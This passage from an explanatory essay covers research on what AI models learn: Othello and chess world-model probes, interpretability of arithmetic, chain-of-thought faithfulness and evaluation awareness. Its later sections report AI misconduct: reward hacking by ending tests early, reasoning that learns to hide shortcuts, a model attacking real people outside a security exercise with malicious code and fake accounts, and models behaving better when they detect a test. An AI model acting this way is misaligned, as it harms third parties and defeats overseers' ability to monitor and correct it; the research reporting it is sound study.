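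A probe can find information that a network never uses, as work on look-ahead in chess networks showed. The Othello researchers therefore edited the representation. When they added the right set of numbers to change a disc from "mine" to "yours" inside the network, its predictions changed to match the altered board. This is much stronger evidence than a high rate of legal moves, because it shows that the representation affects what the model predicts. *MetaOthello* (2026) repeated such edits in networks trained on more than one set of rules, and found that an edit derived from the classic game could also work on a variant.

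OthelloGPT also does well on the behavioural tests. Vafa and colleagues compared the version trained on random legal games with a version trained on championship games:

| Games used in training | Same-state test | Different-state test | Valid games when 10% of moves are replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random legal games | 98% | 100% | 97% |
| Championship games | 0% | 27% | 5% |

Both versions make legal moves when no one interferes with the game. As with the taxis, the model trained only on good play could not reliably make legal moves when the game took an unusual course. The result also shows that a transformer can come close to a perfect score on these tests, so they are not impossibly strict.

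### Enough of the board

The inductive bias probe gave less favourable results for Othello models. Vafa and colleagues randomly labelled each board position 0 or 1 and fine-tuned models on 100 examples. A model that relies on the board should give the same label to any two move lists that lead to the same position. On this measure, where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70 and one with no earlier training scored 0.71.

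The researchers suggest that the models track just enough of the board to find the legal moves. When they trained a model to draw the board, it often drew the wrong one, but that board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. The models also tended to treat different positions alike if they had the same legal moves.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests that Othello training did teach the transformer something reusable about the board. When the task was to judge which colour had more discs, the transformer trained on Othello was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from scratch. The earlier test, which used a hundred examples with arbitrary labels, may be a poor way to bring out what a model has learned. Its scores also depend on the number of examples. With 500 instead of 100, the trained transformer became much better at distinguishing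 different positions but worse at treating identical ones alike.

Research on individual parts of OthelloGPT suggests that the model both tracks the board and relies on many narrow rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes how the network updates its internal representation of the board, then uses it to choose legal moves. A 2024 analysis by Jennifer Lin and colleagues found that it does this with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of rules for particular situations. The two descriptions are compatible because many such rules can together keep the representation fairly accurate.

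A patchwork like this is good enough for most games, but it has weak spots. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) report in *From States to Dynamics* that OthelloGPT gives illegal moves a low probability overall, but that this probability rises to 7.1% near the end of the game.

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, tested chess networks against adversaries that played legal moves chosen to provoke an illegal reply. The most effective adversary succeeded in 97% of games against a network trained on ten million random games. The same network made an illegal reply in only 17% of games when it chose the opponent's moves itself, with any illegal ones corrected. None of the chess networks followed the rules reliably, and in most of them the board that a probe could read had no causal role in the next move. The Othello edits are therefore good evidence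 about OthelloGPT, but other game-playing networks may work differently.

### Tests on large language models

All of these networks are small and were trained on only one kind of data. The largest taxi model has 1.5 billion parameters, and its training data included no street names or physics textbooks. A general language model might do better because it was trained on both, or it might have the same weakness in a less obvious form.

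Vafa and colleagues adapted their tests to puzzles about three people in three seats. Each statement, such as "Person A is in seat 1", rules out some arrangements. Two lists of statements that leave the same arrangements possible should allow the same further statements. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but passed the same-state test only 21% of the time. To pass, it had to give the same verdict for both lists on all five further statements tested. As with the five uses in PotARCin, this scoring rule makes GPT-4 look less consistent than it was.

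In 2025, Vafa and colleagues also tested three reasoning models on orbits: OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model was given 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. Most of the answers were poor. The models could certainly have stated Newton's law if asked, but they didn't recognise that it applied here, and the prompt didn't tell them that the numbers were forces. The experiment covered just five solar systems, so its results are only suggestive.

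*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) used a different test on larger models. The researchers assigned random words to the squares of a hidden grid and showed models a long sequence of words, each a neighbour of the one before. The models then saw examples of a rule, such as "give the word two squares below", and had to apply it to a new word. The researchers looked inside the open models, from the Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 families, and found that these had come to represent the grid's layout. But they were right only about 40% of the time even on the more successful small-grid tasks. Several did much better when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so the rule itself was not the main difficulty.

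GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could often do the task when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Gemini scored close to 100% when given the coordinates, so it could use a map but had trouble making a usable one from the walk. These models date from 2025. Later ones may not have this problem, since GPT-6 Astra succeeded on ARC-AGI-3, where it had to work out the layout of unfamiliar games from its own moves.

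## Addition inside neural networks

Tests with detours and new tasks can show that a network has not learned the right map or law, but they reveal little about how it calculates. Addition is simple enough for researchers to follow the calculation itself. Interpretability research aims to do this by examining a network's internal computation directly. It has largely succeeded for some small networks that only do addition. For language models, it has produced several partial accounts that do not fully agree.

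### Adding on a clock face

In modular addition, numbers start again after a fixed maximum, like the hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 7 + 8 = 3. Each hour covers 30°, so 7 is at 210° and 8 is at 240°. Together they make 450°, which is one full turn plus 90°, or 3 o'clock.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that a small transformer had learned to add in this way. They trained it to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and tested it on the rest. The network represents each number *a* by the cosine and sine of an angle *wa*, where *w* is the size of one step round the circle. It then combines the two numbers according to the usual trigonometric identities:

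cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For 7 and 8 on the 12-hour clock, these come to 0 and 1, which are the cosine and sine of 90°.

Finally, the network gives every possible answer *c* a score, which is a weighted sum of terms of the form

cos(w(a + b − c)).

Each term reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer. With only one circle, a neighboring answer scores almost as high, so the network uses five circles with different step sizes. The table shows how a second circle would help with 7 + 8 on a 12-hour clock.

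| Candidate answer | Steps of 30° | Steps of 150° | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. To check that the network used the circles, Nanda and colleagues also removed parts of the calculation. Accuracy fell to chance when they removed the five step sizes, but performance improved slightly when they removed all the others.

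Inspection also showed that the network had developed a general method for adding before its test score improved. The network quickly memorised its training pairs but did badly on new ones. Its accuracy on new pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the data, then rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that the circular method had been developing gradually all along, and that the jump came later, as training removed the memorised answers.

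### The clock and the pizza

Right answers do not reveal which method produced them, as with Levesque's man who sums lists of numbers. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found a real example in networks that add modulo 59. Two networks with similar designs reached perfect accuracy, and both arranged the numbers in circles. One added angles, as described above, while the other averaged the points for the two numbers being added, which gives a point inside the circle.

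On a 12-hour clock, 7 and 8 add up to 3, and the midpoint between them is in the direction of half past seven. The pairs 5 and 10, 6 and 9, and 1 and 2 also add up to 3, and all these midpoints lie on one line through the centre, running from half past one to half past seven. Every other answer has its own line, so the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is closest to. The regions around the lines look like slices of pizza.

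The pizza method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The sum of 1 and 7 is 8 and the sum of 2 and 8 is 10, but both midpoints are at the centre. This weakness shows up as an extra factor in the score for each answer:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is 0.97 for 7 and 8, but 0 for 1 and 7, which are opposite each other on the circle. The network compensates by using several circles, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When the researchers left it only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%.

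Two measurements told the networks apart:

| Measurement | Clock network | Pizza network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| How alike the effects of small changes to the two inputs are (100% = identical) | 33% | 99% |
| How little the score of the right answer depends on the gap between the inputs (1 = not at all) | 0.85 | 0.17 |

The pizza method begins with an average, so a small change to either number has the same effect. The clock method multiplies, so the effect of changing one number depends on the other. The gap between the two numbers matters in the pizza network because its formula has an extra factor. A researcher could measure the effect of this gap without looking inside the network, using only the scores it gives its answers. Accuracy doesn't show the difference because it records only which answer scored highest.

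Networks designed to rely more on attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions, tended to learn the clock method. Many networks learned neither method. Only about a third of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy arranged their numbers in clean circles, and among networks with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. Zhong and colleagues did not work out how the rest add.

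Whether two networks use the same algorithm also depends on how abstractly a researcher describes it. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes one general description for networks trained on this task, even though their circuits differ.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

Language models are much harder to inspect, partly because a single neuron often takes part in several unrelated jobs. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built a replacement model that imitates parts of the original using 30 million features. Each feature is active on relatively few inputs and often has a recognisable meaning, such as "a number ending in 9". The researchers traced which features led to an answer, then tested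 some of these connections by changing the features in the original model.

For 36 + 59, the trace split into two paths. One estimated the size of the answer, combining "something near 36" and "something near 60" into "a sum near 92". The other combined "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" into "ends in 5". Haiku answered 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools: "I added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1, then added the tens". They traced the answer again in this conversation and found the same features, with no sign of carrying. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, while its method of adding developed separately. The explanation was partly right, since Haiku did combine the 6 and the 9. The trace is also incomplete, so it is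 better evidence that the two paths exist than that Haiku did no carrying.

The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was active in many texts that contained no plus sign. In one table of astronomical measurements, it helped Haiku predict when an observation period would end. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as expected. A test of plain sums could not have shown that Haiku uses the same feature to work out a journal's publication year.

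### Heuristics and helices

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) describe addition in language models quite differently. They examined individual neurons in four open models, mainly Meta's Llama 3 8B, and concluded that the models, like OthelloGPT, rely on a "bag of heuristics", with each rule making certain answers a little more likely. For 226 − 68, one neuron raises the scores of answers between 150 and 180. Suppose a second raises the scores of answers ending in 8, and a third raises the scores of answers between 140 and 165. Only the correct answer, 158, gets a higher score from all three, although none of the neurons has done the subtraction.

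About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the layer, were enough for most of the model's arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to types of rule, such as "the first number is even" or "the result is in this range". They then switched off the neurons for one type at a time. Accuracy on problems to which the rule applied fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other problems fell less. The model could still solve many of the problems to which the rule applied because other rules also supported the right answer.

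Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found something closer to the clock when they studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add numbers up to 99. The models represent a number by its position along a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line combined with a circle makes a helix. On the circle that repeats every 10, the number 36 is at the same point as 46 and 96, so the position gives the last digit. The line and the circle that repeats every 100 give the approximate size.

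To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced the model's internal representation of that number with a helix calculated for the right one. This raised the score of the right answer by about 86% as much as inserting the model's own representation of the right number did. They conclude that the models rotate the helices of the two numbers to make the helix of their sum. But they could not isolate the step that does this, and the helix of the sum fitted Llama less well than the other two models.

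The two accounts may often describe the same neurons, even though one denies that there is an algorithm and the other names it. Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Nikankin and colleagues would treat a neuron that is active for sums ending in 5 as a rule, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would treat it as a wave that repeats every ten numbers. Haiku's two paths fit either description. How far the parts form a single procedure remains in dispute. The helix account is simpler, because a few waves can describe thousands of neurons, but GPT-J with neurons simplified in this way reached only about 75% of the performance it had with the real ones. In April 2026, *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still described a unified understanding of arithmetic in language models as an open problem.

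### Predicting errors on unfamiliar numbers

A good account of how a model adds should also help predict where it will go wrong. GPT-J failed on 19.5% of the sums. Its wrong numerical answers were exactly 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and exactly 10 too high in 27.9%. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that answers that were 10 too low were not especially common when the last digits added up to 10 or more, which is evidence against forgotten carries as the cause.

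The helix suggests a better explanation for answers that are off by 10. The circle that repeats every 10 supports these answers just as strongly as the right one, so if the model's estimate of size is slightly imprecise, the model will get the last digit right and the tens wrong. Kantamneni and Tegmark already knew about these errors when they proposed this explanation, so it isn't a successful prediction. A bag of heuristics with weak rules about size could also produce the same errors.

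Nikankin and colleagues also looked for the cause of errors in Llama 3 8B. They found more relevant neurons for the problems the model got wrong than for those it got right, although they had expected it to fail where it had too few relevant rules. On the problems it got wrong, the neurons' total contribution to the correct answer was slightly smaller. This helps explain an error after it happens, but it would be hard to predict which problems the model will get wrong.

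The two studies reveal little about how models add long numbers. Both used numbers that fit in a single token, up to 99 in one study and about 1,000 in the other. GPT-J seems to represent even three-digit numbers differently from two-digit ones. A longer number is spread over several tokens, so the model also has to line up the digits and carry between them.

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested leading 2025 models on adding two numbers of up to 100 digits each. All of them did worse as the numbers grew, except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code, which made far fewer errors. Two kinds of mistake accounted for 87.9% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 92.4% of those by Gemini without code and 62.9% of those by GPT-5. One is shifting a number by a few places before adding. GPT-5 processes digits in groups of three and was more accurate when the length of the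 numbers was a multiple of three, so the grouping probably causes some of these shifts.

The other kind of error is a close carry, in which a column adds up to 9 and the model carries a 1 anyway, or adds up to 10 and the model fails to carry. These errors look largely random, so, as with the Tower of Hanoi, a small, constant error rate can make the score fall steeply as the numbers get longer. In a random sum, about one column in five adds up to 9 or 10. If a model got 2% of those columns wrong, it would avoid these errors in 92% of 20-digit sums but only 67% of 100-digit sums.

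Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, looked for the source of such slips inside Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as it added three ten-digit numbers. The model writes its answer from left to right, so it has to compute the carry into each column before writing the digits to the right. Wen and colleagues propose that it estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential, and rounds it down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so the potential for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the model should carry 1. A small error in the estimate would not change the carry here, but it could push 0.98 above 1 or 1.02 below 1, and the digit would be off by one. Consistent with this proposal, the model's errors clustered near whole-number thresholds.

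This account also fits the errors on close carries that Bie and colleagues observed in much larger models. A column that adds up to 9 gives a potential between 0.9 and 1, and a column that adds up to 10 gives one between 1 and 1.1, so both are near the threshold. The fit is encouraging because the errors come from other models and another laboratory, but it doesn't show that those models estimate a carry potential.

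Wen and colleagues' results also qualify the claim that language models cannot add long numbers. Even when Qwen wrote a wrong digit, a probe could often read the right one from its internal numbers. The researchers corrected many of the errors by checking two of these internal signals against each other. The probes' own training accounts for some of this success, but Qwen's low score was partly due to its failure to use information it had.

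Carrying was the main problem for Qwen but apparently not for GPT-J. The two findings are compatible because GPT-J produced its whole answer in one step, while Qwen wrote one digit at a time. An explanation of addition in one model may not apply to another.

The sums a model will get wrong are also hard to predict. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tested three versions of a model from different stages of training. They were 96.8% to 100% accurate on sums in which a carry ran through every column, but only 65.6% to 73.8% accurate on sums whose digits only suggested a long chain of carries. Someone judging difficulty by the number of carries would have expected the opposite. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) trained small networks on two-digit sums and tested them on three-digit ones. The errors that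 persisted depended on whether a carry entered the hundreds column, which the networks had never had to add.

Every model these studies looked inside is small or no longer current. The strongest models of late 2026 are closed, so outsiders can study their errors, as Bie and colleagues did with earlier models, but only the companies that own them can trace their calculations.

### Several explanations for one network

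Even with full access, researchers usually see only part of the calculation. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published were ones where it worked. The replacement model does not account for all of the original model's activity, and the researchers grouped related features by hand. The trace of 36 + 59 is good evidence that Haiku can add in this way, but not that it always does.

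Researchers' findings also depend on the terms they use to describe a network. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) examines networks that multiply modulo a prime number. Earlier analyses, which described these networks in terms suited to addition, had found a confusing mixture of every possible frequency and suggested that multiplication needed a less intelligible method. The mixture disappears if each number is described as a power of a fixed base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying the numbers then only requires adding their exponents, which the network can do on a clock.

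The same problem affects the work on language models. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined their types of rule by patterns that people recognise. Kantamneni and Tegmark included a circle of 100 partly because people count in tens. Both teams tested whether what they described affected the model's answers, so their descriptions are more than a matter of taste, but different ones might have passed the same tests.

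To measure how serious this can be, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. One method of computing "exclusive or" checks that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another checks whether only the first or only the second input is true. Both methods always give the same answers, so no test of the network's outputs could distinguish them.

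Examining the network's internals did not settle the question either. The researchers first searched for circuits, parts of the network that could do the whole job alone. They found 85, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or more than 45,000 explanations in all. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for parts of the network that behaved as each algorithm would when they changed the internal values. Both algorithms fit perfectly, in a total of 159 ways. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by the circuit search rose from 38 to 910,000.

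Evidence about a model's process can therefore be as ambiguous as evidence from its outputs. But these counts come from a task with only four possible inputs, and larger tasks may rule out more explanations. Training one network to compute several logical functions at once reduced the counts, at least up to four functions. However, part of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

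Méloux and colleagues suggest that a single explanation may not always be necessary. If the aim is to predict or control a model, two explanations that do this equally well are equally useful. This reply works as long as both explanations give the same predictions in the cases that matter. The clock and pizza explanations both predict every right answer, but they predict different results when a researcher removes all but one circle, so an experiment could distinguish them.

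## What a model's written reasoning shows about its process

Outsiders can't trace the calculations of the strongest models, but they can often read the reasoning a model writes while it works on an answer, called its chain of thought. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) compares this to a student showing their working. Safety researchers value the chain of thought because it may contain information the final answer leaves out.

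A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. If the model writes down an intermediate result, it can use that result later, so its written reasoning is part of the process. But the network does billions of calculations to choose each token, and the text doesn't record them. Ordinary training doesn't require the text to describe those calculations accurately.

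Written reasoning can mislead by omitting whatever decided the answer, or by giving reasons that played no part in it. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carried the 1 when adding 36 and 59 is probably an example of the second. The rules that models wrote for ARC puzzles may also have played no part in their answers.

### The hint experiment

To look for omissions in a model's written reasoning, researchers need an independent way to know what decided its answer. Anthropic's team created one by giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 multiple-choice questions in two versions, one plain and one with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. The hint was sometimes a remark that a professor favoured that answer, and sometimes the answer itself, placed in data attached to the question.

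Suppose a model answers A to a question, but answers C when the same question includes a hint pointing to C. The hint probably caused the change. Models also change their answers by chance, but researchers can estimate how often. If 200 answers switch to the hinted option and 20 switch to each of the other options, chance probably accounts for about 20 of the 200.

When Claude switched to the hinted answer, its reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average. R1's reasoning mentioned it 39% of the time.

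At these rates, finding no mention of a hint in a model's reasoning is very weak evidence that the model didn't use it. Suppose a model uses a hint on 100 of 200 questions, mentions it on 25 of those 100, and never mentions a hint it didn't use. It then leaves the hint out of its reasoning on 175 questions, and it used the hint on 75 of those, or 43%. A reader who started with a 50% estimate that the model had used the hint should lower it only to 43% after finding no mention, but raise it to 100% after finding one.

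In another of Anthropic's experiments, the hints pointed to wrong answers and training rewarded the models for choosing them. After training, the models chose those answers more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Instead, they often wrote misleading arguments for the wrong answer.

In a larger study, models acknowledged hints in their reasoning much more often. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced one of 12 open-weight models. In 55.4% of the cases, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer to the user. In 11.8%, it acknowledged the hint in neither. These figures imply that the reasoning acknowledged the hint about 88% of the time, compared with 25% for Claude. The studies tested different models and may have counted different things, since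 mentioning a hint is easier than stating that it affected the answer. In both studies, the answer alone often didn't reveal the hint's influence.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined clearly illogical steps in models' answers to questions without planted hints. To test whether the models could recognise these steps as illogical, the researchers asked each model to review its own reasoning in a new conversation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, flagged an illogical step in all 13 answers where people had confirmed one, but also in 40 of its other 56 answers. If it had flagged the confirmed cases only as often as the others, it would have had about a 1% chance of flagging all 13. The result suggests that Claude could recognise some of the bad steps it had written, though the evidence is weaker than a perfect score implies because it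 flagged most of the other answers too.

### Tasks that require written reasoning

The hint experiment used a task that a model can do without writing anything useful. Copying an answer takes so little computation that the model can do it while writing a page of unrelated argument. But in a long calculation, the model may have to write down intermediate results to use them later.

Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that a model's written reasoning was more faithful when the model needed it to complete the task. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, discusses this finding.

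Results from ARC-AGI fit this. GPT-5.6 Sol did far better at the games with settings that included keeping its reasoning between moves, and Claude Opus 4.6 applied a rule correctly all five times much less often without its thinking budget. The reasoning must therefore have affected the results. That doesn't show that every sentence in it was accurate, and a model could need some parts of its reasoning and not others.

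Reading the reasoning can also help catch misconduct in long tasks. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had a second model monitor an OpenAI model on programming tasks. When the OpenAI model ended the tests early so that its program appeared to pass, the second model caught 60% of cases from the actions alone and 95% when it could also read the reasoning, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026).

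The hint results and the monitoring results are compatible. A model's written reasoning is a fairly good guide to steps it has to work out at length, but a poor guide to anything that can influence its answer without much work, such as a hint or, probably, a suspicion that the task is a test.

### The Gemini training accident

Since reasoning can reveal misconduct, a developer might consider penalising a model whenever its reasoning mentions any. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google did this by accident, when a penalty for taking shortcuts was also applied to the model's written reasoning. Taking a shortcut, which researchers call reward hacking, means earning a high mark without doing the task as intended, for example by writing a program that recognises the examiner's test cases and prints the expected results.

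Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that Google did not use for any released model. During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's writing. On its own, this looks like a great improvement, since a reader would naturally assume that the model wrote less about shortcuts because it was taking fewer.

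Two other measurements contradict that. Solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The table shows what this would mean for a model that took 100 shortcuts at the start, if the number of shortcuts rose at the same rate as those features.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
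| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

On these assumptions, the number of openly discussed shortcuts fell by only about 10%. The 61% fall is in vocabulary, which can drop much more than the number of discussed shortcuts if the model writes less about each one. If the number of discussed shortcuts had fallen by 61%, only 35 would remain in the example. With 36.4% of all shortcuts unmentioned, the total would be only 54, and the signs of shortcuts should have become much rarer.

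For comparison, Google did a similar run in which the scoring process no longer had access to the reasoning, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, although it comes from small runs of one company's model.

The penalty changed what the reasoning could show about the model's process, because training strengthens whatever scores well. When only the answer is scored, training affects the reasoning indirectly, through the answers it leads to. When the reasoning is scored too, the model also learns to write reasoning that scores well. A low count of suspicious words then leaves the same doubts as any other test score about how the model achieved it. A model can lower the count by taking fewer shortcuts or by mentioning fewer of them, and the count doesn't distinguish between the two.

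OpenAI had seen a similar result in 2025, when its researchers penalised what a model wrote in its reasoning. Naru News reports that the model then misbehaved less often, but when it did, its reasoning no longer mentioned the misconduct. Dragan and Popa cite the Gemini run as an example of why Google does not penalise the content of reasoning.

### Mythos 5 and the people it called simulated

A security test in July 2026 made it urgent to know whether a model's stated reasons decide what it does. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access and without its usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In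 the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as "personas", meaning simulated characters in the exercise. If it attacked because it believed they were simulated, it was mistaken about the facts, and better information should have stopped it.

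In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at AISI by replaying the task in a simulation without internet access. Mythos 5 relied on a summary of its earlier work, so they edited the summary to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, or that the internet was real. They let the model carry on in some replays, and in others asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

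After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 replays.

The edits changed the model's answers about the maintainer without changing what it did, so a mistaken belief can't fully explain its behavior. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's alignment training, which is meant to make the model act as intended, may work better for direct questions than for long, difficult tasks. Asking the question may also lead the model to consider something it had ignored during the task. Across the models that attacked in these replays, the reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the attacks.

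The model's arguments were also suspiciously one-sided. The researchers compiled 15 types of clearly invalid argument, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas ordinary errors should sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion. For instance, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant, but a human programmer who used the assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues call this pattern "motivated reasoning", probably directed at finishing the task. They took the arguments from the model's answers to direct questions, but they found similar ones in a preliminary look at its chain of thought.

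### Why newer models attacked less

Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 similar simulated scenarios. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason it gave when it didn't.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
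| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have perfect scores. If their stated reasons are accurate, only Opus 5.5 would be likely to keep its score once the attack became easier. The scores don't show this difference, and the stated reasons come from the same kind of text that proved unreliable in Mythos 5.

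Anthropic's training may explain the fall from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, but the newer Claude models also mentioned much more often in their reasoning that they might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as intended. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs, although it identified the purpose in 45% when the researchers asked. The newer models may have learned to respect the limits of a task, or they may have behaved well because they recognised the test. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation.

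In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. This belief could make a model look worse than it is, because a model that thinks nobody can be hurt may attack more readily than it would in real use. If the model recognises that its alignment is being tested, however, it could behave better than usual and look better than it is. Even so, Astra's instructions put these targets out of scope whether or not they were real.

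Counting how often a model mentions being tested in its written reasoning probably underestimates how often it recognises a test. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic's interpretability tools indicated that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, suspected it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts without writing this down.

For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had a second model judge whether signs of test awareness inside the network were connected to something the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the second model found a connection in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema points out, these figures don't show how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. A model that recognises a test but behaves as it would outside one poses no problem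 for the evaluator.

### Comparing the same task with and without a sign of a test

Pfungst found out what Clever Hans was doing by asking the same questions and changing only the cues from the questioner. A similar experiment could show whether a model behaves better because it is better aligned or because it recognises tests. The evaluator would give the model the same task under two conditions, changing only how likely the model is to think the task is a test. A model that has learned to respect limits should behave equally well in both conditions, but one that behaves well because it recognises tests should do worse when it sees no sign of one.

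peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried a small version of this with a task that tempted models to cheat. One set of runs began with an extra line telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring its behaviour. These are the shares of runs in which two Claude models took the shortcut:

| Model | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
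| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line made little difference to Fable 5.1 but a large one to Fable 5.2. At least on this task, Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1, by 46 percentage points with the line and 23 without it. An evaluator who compared the models only with the line, which identified the task as a test, would have found twice the improvement seen without it.

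peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 may also have recognised the test in some of the runs without the line, in which case even the 23 points would be too generous. On the other hand, the line may have worked as a reminder to behave well, whether or not the model thought that anyone was measuring it. A third set of runs, with a reminder that didn't mention a test, would help to distinguish these explanations.

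Researchers with access to a model's internals could change its representation of being in a test, much as the Othello researchers changed a disc from "mine" to "yours". If the model then misbehaved more often on the same task, recognising the test must have caused some of its good behaviour. They would also have to make unrelated changes of the same size for comparison, because any disturbance to a network might make it behave worse.

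## The AGI declarations of September 2026 and the dispute over moved goalposts

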